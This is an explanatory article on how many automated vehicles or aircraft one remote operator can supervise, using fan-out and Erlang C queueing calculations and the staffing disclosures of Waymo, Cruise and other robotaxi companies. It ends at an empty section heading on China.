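# How many vehicles one remote operator supervises in robotaxis, mines, railways and air traffic control, and what that shows for uncrewed aircraft

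## What does a remote supervision ratio count?

Remote supervision means that people in a control room look after vehicles with no driver or pilot aboard. Robotaxi companies, driverless railways and mines with driverless haul trucks work this way, usually with far fewer people than vehicles. Air traffic controllers have each handled many aircraft for decades, though most of those aircraft carry crews. The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles or aircraft per remote operator on duty. A remote operator is anyone away from the vehicle who monitors, advises or commands it.

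The aviation industry is now choosing its own supervision ratios. A conventional airliner has two pilots, but companies that build uncrewed aircraft want one person to supervise several aircraft. In July 2026 the air taxi developer Wisk worked with NASA to simulate one person supervising three aircraft. A Wisk manager told AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, that proving this safe and efficient was "paramount" to making air taxis affordable. According to Aviation Week, Wisk expects to start service with three aircraft per supervisor and later move to five, eight, or ten or more.

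Drone companies talk about larger numbers. An AIN (2026) article on the industry's shortage of technicians said that a typical operation beyond the pilot's sight, flown under a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), now involves a handful of simultaneous flights. That could rise to 100 or 200 under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rules. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent its final text for White House review on July 10. These figures count the aircraft in one operation, so calculating a supervision ratio also requires the number of people supervising them.

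A company that wants approval for ten aircraft per person can point to robotaxi fleets with dozens of cars per person. But these ratios don't show what each person does, and people in the field already disagree about which jobs are comparable. US Senator Markey (2026), who wrote to robotaxi companies in February, likened their remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground. The robotaxi company Waymo publicly called the analogy wrong, because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration and Waymo's staff do not continuously watch any vehicle.

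### Vehicles over people

The ratio depends on which vehicles and which operators are counted. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and employs 100 remote operators. At a given moment in the afternoon, 700 vehicles are in service, of which 400 are moving and 300 are waiting between trips. At the same moment, 25 operators are on duty, and 10 of them are dealing with a request.

| Vehicles counted | Per operator employed (100) | Per operator on duty (25) | Per operator handling a request (10) |
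|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet (1,000) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| In service (700) | 7 | 28 | 70 |
| Moving (400) | 4 | 16 | 40 |

Every figure in the table is calculated correctly, but a company raising money has a reason to quote the 100, and a union arguing about staffing has a reason to quote the 4. For judging safety, it makes sense to divide by the number of people on duty, because only they can answer a call. The vehicle count should leave out those that cannot get into trouble, such as a car parked in a depot or an aircraft in a hangar.

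A service that runs around the clock employs many more staff than it has on duty at any one time. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, a driverless truck company, with staff working four days one week and three the next. Each person averages 42 hours a week, so keeping one desk occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes four employees, not counting holiday cover. The number of vehicles per employee is therefore a quarter of the number per desk.

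Published figures rarely count vehicles and operators on the same basis. For example, in its letter to Markey, Waymo reported a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but did not say how many of the vehicles were driving or carrying passengers at the time.

A ratio also depends on who counts as an operator. When remote staff cannot resolve a Motional robotaxi's problem, the company may send a field crew, which no ratio includes. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* describes a separate fleet manager who handles scheduling and dispatch, so the supervisor can concentrate on the flights. The FAA proposed two positions for drone companies: a flight coordinator who directly oversees aircraft and an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety. Counting the operations supervisor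 changes the ratio considerably for a small company.

Finally, some operators are assigned particular vehicles, while others share them. At Wisk, one person follows three particular flights. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent is an average over a pool of agents, each of whom answers one request and then returns to the pool. Aviation researchers write "m:N" for a team of m remote pilots who jointly manage N aircraft, as in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025).

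### Four jobs with one name

People use "supervision" for at least four kinds of work. The best way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person has to notice the problem or the automation has to detect it and send a request, a test from the vehicle safety researcher Koopman in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*.

In remote driving, a person directly controls a vehicle's steering, speed or path from a distance. That person has to see hazards as a driver in the seat would, and can realistically do this for only one vehicle at a time. Tesla allows remote driving of its robotaxis only as a last resort. Its letter to Markey limits the takeover to cars moving at 2 mph or less and caps the speed afterwards at 10 mph. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) defines remote driving as beginning when the operator's input goes straight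 to the vehicle's controllers or actuators. Under this definition, an operator with a steering wheel may not be driving. In the paper's hypothetical example, the operator steers around an object on the screen, but the car's software uses the movement only as an answer to whether the object is a real obstacle, and the car still drives itself.

Continuous monitoring means watching a set of vehicles with the duty to notice problems that the vehicles have not reported. Wisk's supervisor does this for the whole of each flight. For staffing, monitoring needs its own category because it takes up attention even when nothing goes wrong. As a matter of definition, Shi and colleagues reasonably decline to treat it as a separate form of remote operation, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it.

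British definitions go further and count some monitoring as driving. The Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, considers a person who must watch the road and apply an emergency brake to be performing part of the driving task. The standards body BSI (2023) adapted its definition from that advice. Under these definitions, someone who had to watch the road for ten robotaxis and brake in an emergency would be driving all ten.

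In remote assistance, an operator gives information or advice to an automated vehicle that keeps control of its own movement, usually when the vehicle sends a request. The operator might confirm the colour of a traffic light or suggest a path around a blocked lane. Waymo's service is the standard example. Assistance permits much higher ratios than monitoring because the automation has to detect problems, so the operator spends time only on vehicles that report them.

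Remote assistance can also fail without anybody in the control room knowing. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* attributes many robotaxi incidents to cars that did not detect it was time to ask for help, such as cars that drove into freshly poured concrete. So a low request rate, and the high ratio it allows, can come from very capable automation or from automation that often fails to detect when it needs help. Someone would need the incident record to tell which.

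A remote operator's job can fall into more than one category. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive assistance, which the vehicle requests, from proactive assistance, which the operator starts after spotting a need. An operator who provides both needs time to watch for problems as well as to answer requests.

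Air traffic control differs from the other cases because the controller directs vehicles that have their own crew or automation. The controller looks for conflicts between aircraft, while the pilots handle and report problems such as a failing engine or a sick passenger. Andy Lacher of NASA told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) that a controller with 15 or more flights is managing a single chunk of airspace. A remote pilot whose aircraft are in several different places has to keep a separate picture of each, and may have to talk to several controllers at once. A controller's ability to handle 15 flights is therefore weak evidence that a remote pilot could supervise 15 aircraft.

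### What happens while nobody answers

The fallback state is the condition a vehicle reaches by itself when it cannot continue and no operator answers, for example because the operators are busy or the connection has failed. Road standards call it the minimal risk condition, and for a car it usually means stopping, preferably on the shoulder. Aurora says it requires that a truck's safety not depend on a specialist responding to its request, and that without a response the truck would pull off the freeway or make a similar manoeuvre.

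*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) points out that a "minimal risk" condition is the least risky state available in the circumstances, which is not necessarily a safe one. A car that has stopped in a live traffic lane may have taken the least risky option and still be in danger. The paper also lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop this way, including sensor faults, flash ice and the loss of its radio link.

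Somebody then has to get the vehicle moving again. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin note that the international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter, because it always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. They find almost nothing in the regulations about how the operator should do this. A good fallback therefore removes the urgency of a request but not the work, which can pile up.

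The response deadline is how long a vehicle can safely wait for an operator to act. Suppose one operator covers 20 vehicles, each request takes 30 seconds to settle, and all 20 vehicles send one at the same moment. The operator reaches the last vehicle after nine and a half minutes. If every vehicle has stopped somewhere it can safely stay for 15 minutes, 20 vehicles per operator is tolerable even in this case. With a deadline of ten seconds, even two vehicles per operator is too many whenever their requests overlap.

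The deadline is easy to confuse with two other times that companies publish. Waymo gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and says that its staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer. Neither figure shows how long the car could safely wait. In continuous monitoring, the deadline runs from the moment the trouble starts, so the time the operator takes to notice it leaves less time to respond.

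Supervisors can also be slow to respond after a quiet period. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) describes supervisors who grow bored and less alert when little happens and can be overwhelmed in an emergency. Wisk's aircraft would begin an emergency landing automatically, without waiting for a response from the ground. If that works as intended, it would do more to justify a high ratio than operator training could. However, an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so its emergency landing takes longer than a car's emergency stop.

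### Five questions for each industry

A NASA team at Langley Research Center tried to work out how many aircraft one person could monitor. One of its engineers told Aerospace America that the answer depended on "What are you asking the operator to do?" The same question needs to be asked about the other industries, along with four more.

1. What does the operator do? The Langley team judged that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. That rests on operators' comments about static mock-ups, so it is a warning about extrapolation more than a measured limit.

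2. Who detects trouble? If the operator does, the ratio depends on how much one person can watch. If the automation does, it depends on how reliably the automation recognises its own limits.

3. What happens if nobody answers? The reply has to include where the vehicle ends up, how long it can stay there and who recovers it.

4. How often does a vehicle need help, and for how long? In an experiment that Saephan and Sadler describe, twelve licensed pilots handled radio calls for either four or twelve simulated air taxis. With twelve, their workload ratings came close to the top of the scale. But a single northbound flight required seven calls, so more aircraft also meant more calls, and the comparison cannot separate the two. A NASA-sponsored working group thinks the number of exceptions that need a human matters more than the number of aircraft. Research from its July 2025 meeting pointed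 to communication requirements in particular, according to DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026).

5. Do requests come together? A fleet in which each vehicle needs help once a day is easy to staff if the requests are scattered, and may be impossible to staff if they all arrive in the minute after a power cut. Zoox says it will reduce the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff get too busy. An aircraft operator could hold departures in the same way, but would still have to look after everything already in the air.

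## How is the number of vehicles per operator calculated?

Calculations of a supervision ratio start with how long a vehicle can operate without help and how long a person takes to help it. Robotics researchers combine these times into a simple upper limit called fan-out. Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, also accounts for the time vehicles wait when several need help at once.

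### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one user can effectively operate at once. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. A robot that works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so ten of them would take up all of it. In general:

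fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

The paper's example is a robot that travels in one compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. To measure its neglect time, researchers could start it at random places with random goals and time how long it keeps going. More trees per acre would shorten the neglect time, so the result describes a robot in a particular environment. A slower robot would have a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out, but it would take longer to arrive.

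Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people more robots than they can handle, counting how many are working on average, and solving the equation for interaction time. Olsen and Wood used the equation this way in *Fan-out*.

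The equation treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to choose between and must work out the next one's situation after each switch. They think this switching probably contributes most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. A company that doubles its vehicles' neglect time therefore may not double the number of vehicles each operator can supervise.

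### Waiting and unnoticed problems

Fan-out also assumes that each robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Ten robots that each need one minute in ten can manage this only by taking turns perfectly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Without the waiting time, this equation is equivalent to the original. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The second delay comes from lost situation awareness, meaning the operator's picture of what is happening is out of date. If the robot in the example waits one minute for the operator to become free and another for the operator to notice it, its fan-out drops from 10 to 4.

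Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated military drones that flew themselves towards targets. The operator's job was to monitor the drones and change the plan after unexpected events. There were four versions of the planning software, with three people using each:

- a table of times and tasks
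- a graphical timeline
- a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. An interaction took 82 seconds on average, and the average wait for a busy operator was 35 seconds. Waits due to lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The cut was 36% even for the highly automated version, which had automatic arming and firing.

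People who received recommendations had particular trouble, becoming absorbed in improving the schedule and missing drones that needed them. With three people per version, the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Still, faster decisions would have done little to shorten the largest delay, and that delay is a problem for any job that involves continuous monitoring. In remote assistance the vehicle sends a request, so the operator is less likely to overlook it. But if the vehicle fails to detect its own trouble, it sends no request and the same delay returns.

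### Offered load and utilisation

For a remote assistance centre, the calculation usually starts with the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the time each request takes. Suppose each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, close to a rate that the robotaxi company Cruise once reported. That could mean a one-minute request about every 33 minutes, or 1.8 requests an hour. Twenty vehicles would make 36 requests an hour, creating 36 minutes of work. The offered load is therefore 0.6, and a single operator on duty would be busy 60% of the time on average, a figure called utilisation.

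A vehicle that needs an operator's attention 3% of the time has a fan-out of about 33 (100% ÷ 3%). An operator supervising that many vehicles would be busy all the time and could never clear a backlog, so the workable number is lower.

The number of vehicles per operator depends partly on how busy a person can be and still perform well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Saephan and Sadler cite the same limit and add that performance also suffers below 40%. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, an operator can supervise between 13 and 23 vehicles within these limits. Both limits are rules of thumb from research on people controlling several drones, and air traffic control has its own workload thresholds.

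Saephan and Sadler applied queueing theory to the radio calls in their air taxi experiment. They timed 1,075 calls, which averaged 14.6 seconds when a pilot had four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. At 13.6 seconds per call, a pilot would reach 70% utilisation at about 185 calls an hour, enough for about 26 flights at seven calls each. But the timings covered only the period from when the pilot pressed the transmit button until the exchange ended, so the estimate doesn't include time for deciding what to say or watching the aircraft.

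### The Erlang C formula

Utilisation measures the average workload, but requests arrive unevenly, so some may have to wait. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new request will wait. It is named after A. K. Erlang, who worked on telephone traffic in the 1910s, and call centres still use it to plan staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long, and that any operator can take any request.

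Call the number of operators m and the offered load a. The calculation has three steps.

1. Add up S = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … , stopping at the term aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)!. Each term is proportional to the chance that a particular number of operators are busy, from none up to all but one.
2. Calculate T = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a). This covers every situation in which all the operators are busy, whatever the length of the queue.
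3. Divide T by S + T. The result is the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy.

With one operator and a load of 0.6, S is 1 and T is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The share that waits is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. With a single operator, this share always equals the utilisation.

If 20 operators share 400 vehicles, there are still 20 vehicles per operator, and each operator is still busy 60% of the time. The offered load is 12, S is about 159,300 and T is about 3,940, so only 2.4% of requests wait. A request now waits only if all 20 operators are busy at once, whereas a lone operator has no one else to take a second call.

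The table extends the comparison to higher ratios, again assuming that each vehicle needs help 3% of the time and each request takes one minute. The average waits include requests that an operator answers immediately.

| Vehicles per operator | Utilisation | One operator alone: share that waits | One operator alone: average wait | Twenty sharing: share that waits | Twenty sharing: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
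| 20 | 60% | 60% | 90 seconds | 2.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| 23 | 70% | 70% | 140 seconds | 9.4% | 0.9 seconds |
| 27 | 80% | 80% | 240 seconds | 26% | 3.8 seconds |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 540 seconds | 55% | 17 seconds |

The formula's result is slightly too high for a very small fleet, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't make another request. Correcting for this gives 54% instead of 60% for one operator with 20 vehicles.

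A company could use the benefit of sharing to employ fewer operators. If 14 operators looked after the 400 vehicles, 48% of requests would wait, still a smaller share than with a lone operator. But they would be busy 86% of the time, above the 70% limit. In a large shared group, operators are likely to become overworked before the queue becomes long.

*Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effect of sharing operators at a realistic scale, that of a city. It assumes that 10% of vehicles are driverless and that each needs ten minutes of help every 11,000 miles. To keep the share of requests that find every operator busy to at most one in 1,000, New York would need 103 operators at peak times and Buffalo would need 13. Each New York operator would cover more than twice as many miles as one in Buffalo, although the vehicles are equally reliable in both cities.

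Averages are not enough when requests must be answered quickly. With one-minute requests and a ten-second deadline, the lone operator with 20 vehicles would miss the deadline 56% of the time. The 20 operators sharing 400 vehicles would miss it 0.6% of the time, or four to five times an hour. That may be acceptable for a taxi waiting at the kerb, but not if a missed deadline could cause a crash.

The benefit also disappears if operators cannot take each other's calls. Wisk's supervisor follows three particular flights, and so is closer to the lone operator than to the shared group. A high ratio at a robotaxi assistance centre therefore depends partly on call sharing, which Wisk does not plan to use.

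### When vehicles need three times as much help

Suppose snow triples the help rate, so that each vehicle needs help 9% of the time. The lone operator now receives 108 one-minute requests an hour and can handle 60, so the queue grows by 48 requests every hour. The shared group receives 36 requests a minute and can handle 20, so its queue grows by 16 every minute. Erlang C doesn't apply here because it requires the offered load to be smaller than the number of operators. Above that point, the queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at the same rate.

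In a real fleet the growth would eventually stop, because waiting vehicles make no new requests. With one operator and 20 vehicles, the fleet would settle at about 11 vehicles driving and nine stopped. With 20 operators and 400 vehicles, nearly 180 would be stopped at any time. This assumes the vehicles can stop and wait safely.

Returning to the original standard, in which no more than 2.4% of requests wait, would take 50 operators, or eight vehicles per operator instead of 20. A ratio that a company demonstrates in good weather may therefore be a poor guide to the staff it needs in bad weather.

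### Goodall's estimate for the United States

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. Its central figures give 19,072 operators, compared with the 4.4 million people who then worked as drivers.

No public figure existed for how often such cars would need help, so Goodall used the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California left automated mode in 2018, which he converted to once per 397 hours of driving. He assumed five minutes of help each time, so a car would need help about 0.02% of the time. About 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Operators would work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off.

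He also required that, per hour of driving, a car should be no more likely to need help and find no operator available than an airline pilot is to become medically unable to fly. Lowering the permitted failure rate from one in 100 to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the staff, because random variation is small compared with the total load when thousands of operators work in one group.

The help rate and handling time matter far more. The country would need 4,074 operators if each request took one minute and 37,538 if each took ten. If each request took five minutes and each vehicle made one request per hour of driving, the country would need about 7.2 million operators, more than the number of professional drivers.

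The 19,072 operators include people who are off shift. By the same formula, roughly 5,600 would be on duty in the busiest hour, or one for about every 4,500 moving vehicles. The staffing figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) give about 43 vehicles per agent, a ratio about a hundred times lower even though it includes parked cars. The main reason is probably that Waymo's cars get help more often than the cars in Goodall's data. Those cars had a human driver on board who took over mostly when something had gone wrong, while Waymo's current agents also answer routine questions. Goodall warned that future vehicles might request help more often than the test data suggested.

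His operators would also be busy for about 95% of the peak hour. Keeping that at or below 70% would raise the total to nearly 26,000 operators. That is still a tiny workforce for the whole country, so this limit doesn't invalidate his estimate, but a help rate closer to 3% would, because it is more than 100 times the rate he assumed.

Goodall tested the system against a hypothetical terrorist attack that puts a million extra cars on the road in the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests would wait, for eight seconds on average. These figures assume that each car needs help as often as usual. With operators already busy 95% of the time, a 10% rise in requests per car across the country would make the queue grow without limit.

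Later work has mostly reused the estimate or studied other kinds of remote operation. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) repeats the figure of 19,072, using the same 2018 help rate. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than cars and finds that the effect on service depends on the number of cars relative to the work.

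*An Agent-Based discrete event simulation of teleoperated driving in freight Transport* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a staffing figure. It simulates Dutch freight trucks that an operator drives remotely for the whole trip. The operator can take another truck while the first is loading or unloading. One operator for every 1.7 trucks was always enough to avoid delays, and up to 2.5 trucks per operator was feasible if small delays were acceptable. Goodall's figure is 4,500 vehicles per operator, and the difference is almost entirely because the truck needs a person whenever it moves, while Goodall's car needs one for five minutes in 397 hours.

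### What the formulas leave out

In Erlang C, an operator is equally fast and accurate at the start and end of a shift. Goodall took his 12-hour shifts from the emergency services, and a reviewer of his paper pointed out that remote operators might need shorter shifts with more breaks. More breaks would add to the payroll without changing the number of vehicles per operator on duty. Slower work towards the end of a shift would reduce that number, because each request would take longer.

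Too little work can also be a problem. In a Coventry University study of people monitoring small fleets of automated vehicles, some operators with only three vehicles intervened too often. The university found five vehicles workable and suggests that monitoring three wasn't challenging enough. Under a queueing formula, three vehicles would always appear safer than five, because fewer vehicles mean shorter waits.

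Another gap is the time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. An operator in a shared group may connect to a car they have never seen, on a street they don't know, and must work out what is happening from camera images. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that a remote operator's situation awareness differs significantly from that of a driver in the car. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of the interaction in their experiment, because mouse movements don't show when a person has understood a problem.

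If orientation adds 20 seconds to each one-minute request, the offered load of the 400 vehicles rises from 12 to 16, and the share of requests that wait rises from 2.4% to 26%. The extra time operators need to understand vehicles they have not been following may therefore reduce some of the benefit of sharing operators.

The most serious omission is that requests are often not independent. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first car to reach it asks for help and so do the cars behind. When they allowed for strongly clustered requests, the number of operators New York needed rose 18%, from 103 to 122. The increase was proportionally larger for Buffalo's smaller group, which rose 38%, from 13 to 18.

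One vehicle can also create several requests at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a proposed system in which a car that expects difficulty sends data on its current state to a remote centre. The centre simulates what might happen next and passes the simulations to several operators at the same time, so their answers are ready before the car reaches the problem. This briefly reverses the usual ratio, with many people helping one vehicle, and it requires a staffing model in which requests arrive in large batches.

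Sharing operators gives much less protection when one event affects the whole fleet, as a power cut in San Francisco affected Waymo's. Suppose a quarter of the vehicles in the earlier example request one minute of help at once, on top of the normal requests. The lone operator has five extra requests and 40% of their time to spare, so clearing them takes about 12 and a half minutes. The group of 20 has 100 extra requests and the equivalent of eight spare operators, so it takes just as long.

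More staff would shorten the delay, but their utilisation might fall below 40% on ordinary days. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies need a way to bring in extra remote staff quickly after a power cut or an earthquake. Companies would then not have to keep the extra staff idle, provided that the vehicles can wait safely until the staff arrive.

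## What have robotaxi companies disclosed about their remote staff?

Robotaxi companies have published little of the data needed for these calculations. Cruise gave journalists rough figures for its own cars in 2023. Waymo has since published how many operators it has on duty, but it keeps its request rate secret.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. In November 2023, a month after a collision led it to ground its whole fleet, it confirmed that its staff were assisting each car 2% to 4% of the time, with a session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, as The Truth About Cars reported in *Shocker*, and the assistants gave route advice but did not steer.

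These figures are consistent. At an average of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover four to five miles, so each session would last about 20 to 50 seconds. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would be busy 30% to 80% of the time. The middle of that range, 55%, is below the 70% limit. It isn't clear whether Cruise was counting only the cars on the road or its whole driverless fleet.

The New York Times published a very different figure that month, 1.5 staff per Cruise car. It covered operations staff in general, of whom remote assistants can have been only a small part. At about four employees per desk, one assistant on duty per 15 to 20 cars means roughly 0.2 to 0.3 assistants on the payroll per car. The other 1.2 or more people per car must have had different jobs. The Times figure is useful for working out whether robotaxis save labour, but not how many cars one person can look after.

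### Waymo's 70 agents

Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies on February 3, 2026. Waymo gave the most detailed answers. According to its letter to Markey, about 70 agents are on duty for its 3,000 cars. They work at two centres in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and two in the Philippines, where about half of them are based. If one centre has an outage, its work is automatically reassigned to another.

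A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could proceed without help. Software then looks for an available agent certified for that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving and working on the problem while it waits, and it can use or reject the advice it receives.

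Certification makes Waymo's agents less interchangeable than the operators in the Erlang C calculation, who can all take any request. Only Waymo's Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police officers and towing. Waymo includes this team in the 70, so if the split between countries is the same on every shift, at most about 35 people on duty worldwide can do that work, and probably fewer. A much larger group can answer minor questions, such as one about a blocked lane.

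Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars request help, arguing that the raw number would reveal little about how well they drive. It said that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to counting requests, because one withdrawn after two seconds takes hardly any of an agent's time. But it doesn't apply to utilisation, the share of agents' time spent handling requests, which Waymo didn't disclose either. The company tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

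Waymo also listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among its trade secrets, in the same letter that gave its fleet size and the number of agents on duty. Futurism used those figures to calculate a ratio of about 41 cars per agent, though 3,000 cars divided by 70 agents is closer to 43.

### Counting only the cars that are moving

The figure of 43 includes cars that are charging, parked or in a workshop. Waymo's mileage allows a better estimate. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty for 168 hours provide 11,760 agent-hours. Each agent-hour therefore covers about 340 miles of driving. The number of moving cars this represents depends on their average speed, including stops at traffic lights:

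| Average speed | Cars moving at once | Moving cars per agent on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |

The result is close to Cruise's 15 to 20 vehicles per remote operator. Waymo's ratio may therefore look higher than Cruise's largely because Waymo counted parked cars, although Cruise may have counted some too.

The estimate also implies a limit on how much help Waymo's cars could be getting. If agents were busy 70% of the time, each moving car could have an agent's attention for 3% to 5% of its driving time, or a little over a minute per paid trip. Cruise's cars needed help 2% to 4% of the time, so Waymo's staffing is no evidence that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. They may need far less, with many agents waiting for work on an ordinary day, but showing that would require data on the cars' requests for help.

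According to a comment published by Human Progress, 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the cars handled the vast majority of driving situations alone. This is correct, and it means that people are not secretly driving the cars, since nobody can drive 14 at once. However, a car that needs help 4% of the time also drives itself the vast majority of the time, and an operator who is busy 70% of the time can supervise only about 17 such cars.

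These are averages over a whole week, including overnight. If 50% more cars than average were moving on a busy evening and Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, there would be 20 to 34 moving cars per agent. Waymo may well have more agents on duty in the evening, but it has not published staffing by time of day.

Counting only cars with passengers would lower the ratio. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). If that had been true of the whole fleet in February, each agent would have had roughly seven to 12 cars with passengers. But an empty car can still block a fire engine or hit a pedestrian, so a safety calculation should include it.

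Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relayed a city-by-city count from Bloomberg that adds up to at least 3,800 cars in September. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 cars by October and a plan to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not appear to have updated its count of agents. If 70 are still on duty, the ratio for the whole fleet would now be about 57 cars per agent.

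That increase might not mean more work per agent. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put the company's driving at 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, roughly the same as in February. The two figures may not cover the same driving. But if total mileage has stayed level while the fleet has grown, each car is driving less on average, and the number of moving cars per agent has hardly changed.

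At 43 cars per agent, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 agents on duty and about 1,900 on the payroll. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, software improvements have reduced requests per mile and will continue to do so.

### The other American companies

None of the other six companies told Markey how many remote operators it had on duty. Their letters give more detail about what the operators can do. The table also includes delays that some companies reported to Markey's staff in later correspondence.

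| Company | What remote staff can do | Network delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, a tool it had used only in training | 150 ms median from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
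| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms typically, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |

Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. The company explained that direct control lets an operator move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field representative. That is an advantage over a fallback state that leaves the car blocking a lane, but the operator can do nothing else while driving the car. If an ordinary request takes 30 seconds and one in every hundred instead requires ten minutes of remote driving, those rare cases would raise the workload by 19%.

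Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time, across all its centres. When demand on them is high, it can offer fewer robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer sessions to another centre. Zoox has no single supervision ratio, because the numbers of cars and operators both change with demand. It didn't disclose how busy staff must be before it holds cars back, which is the figure that would matter to a regulator.

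Motional was the only company to give figures on how its requests for remote help have changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share is now about 6%. Motional credits better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These shares don't show how the total number of requests changed. If other kinds of requests stayed constant, the total fell by almost 90%, and the number of cars per operator could have risen greatly. But if the total stayed constant, other requests became more than nine times as common, and the number of cars per operator may not have risen at all.

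May Mobility gave a better reason than most for withholding its request rate. It argued that companies have no standard way of measuring remote assistance sessions, so the figures could mislead. Waymo's count, for example, would include requests that the car then resolves without an agent. But that is a reason to agree on a definition, which regulators could set.

The companies also differ in how long their operators work. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours of a shift at the desk, while Interiano describes 12-hour shifts with breaks at Aurora. None of the letters includes evidence on how an operator's accuracy changes over a shift.

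### Remote staff in China

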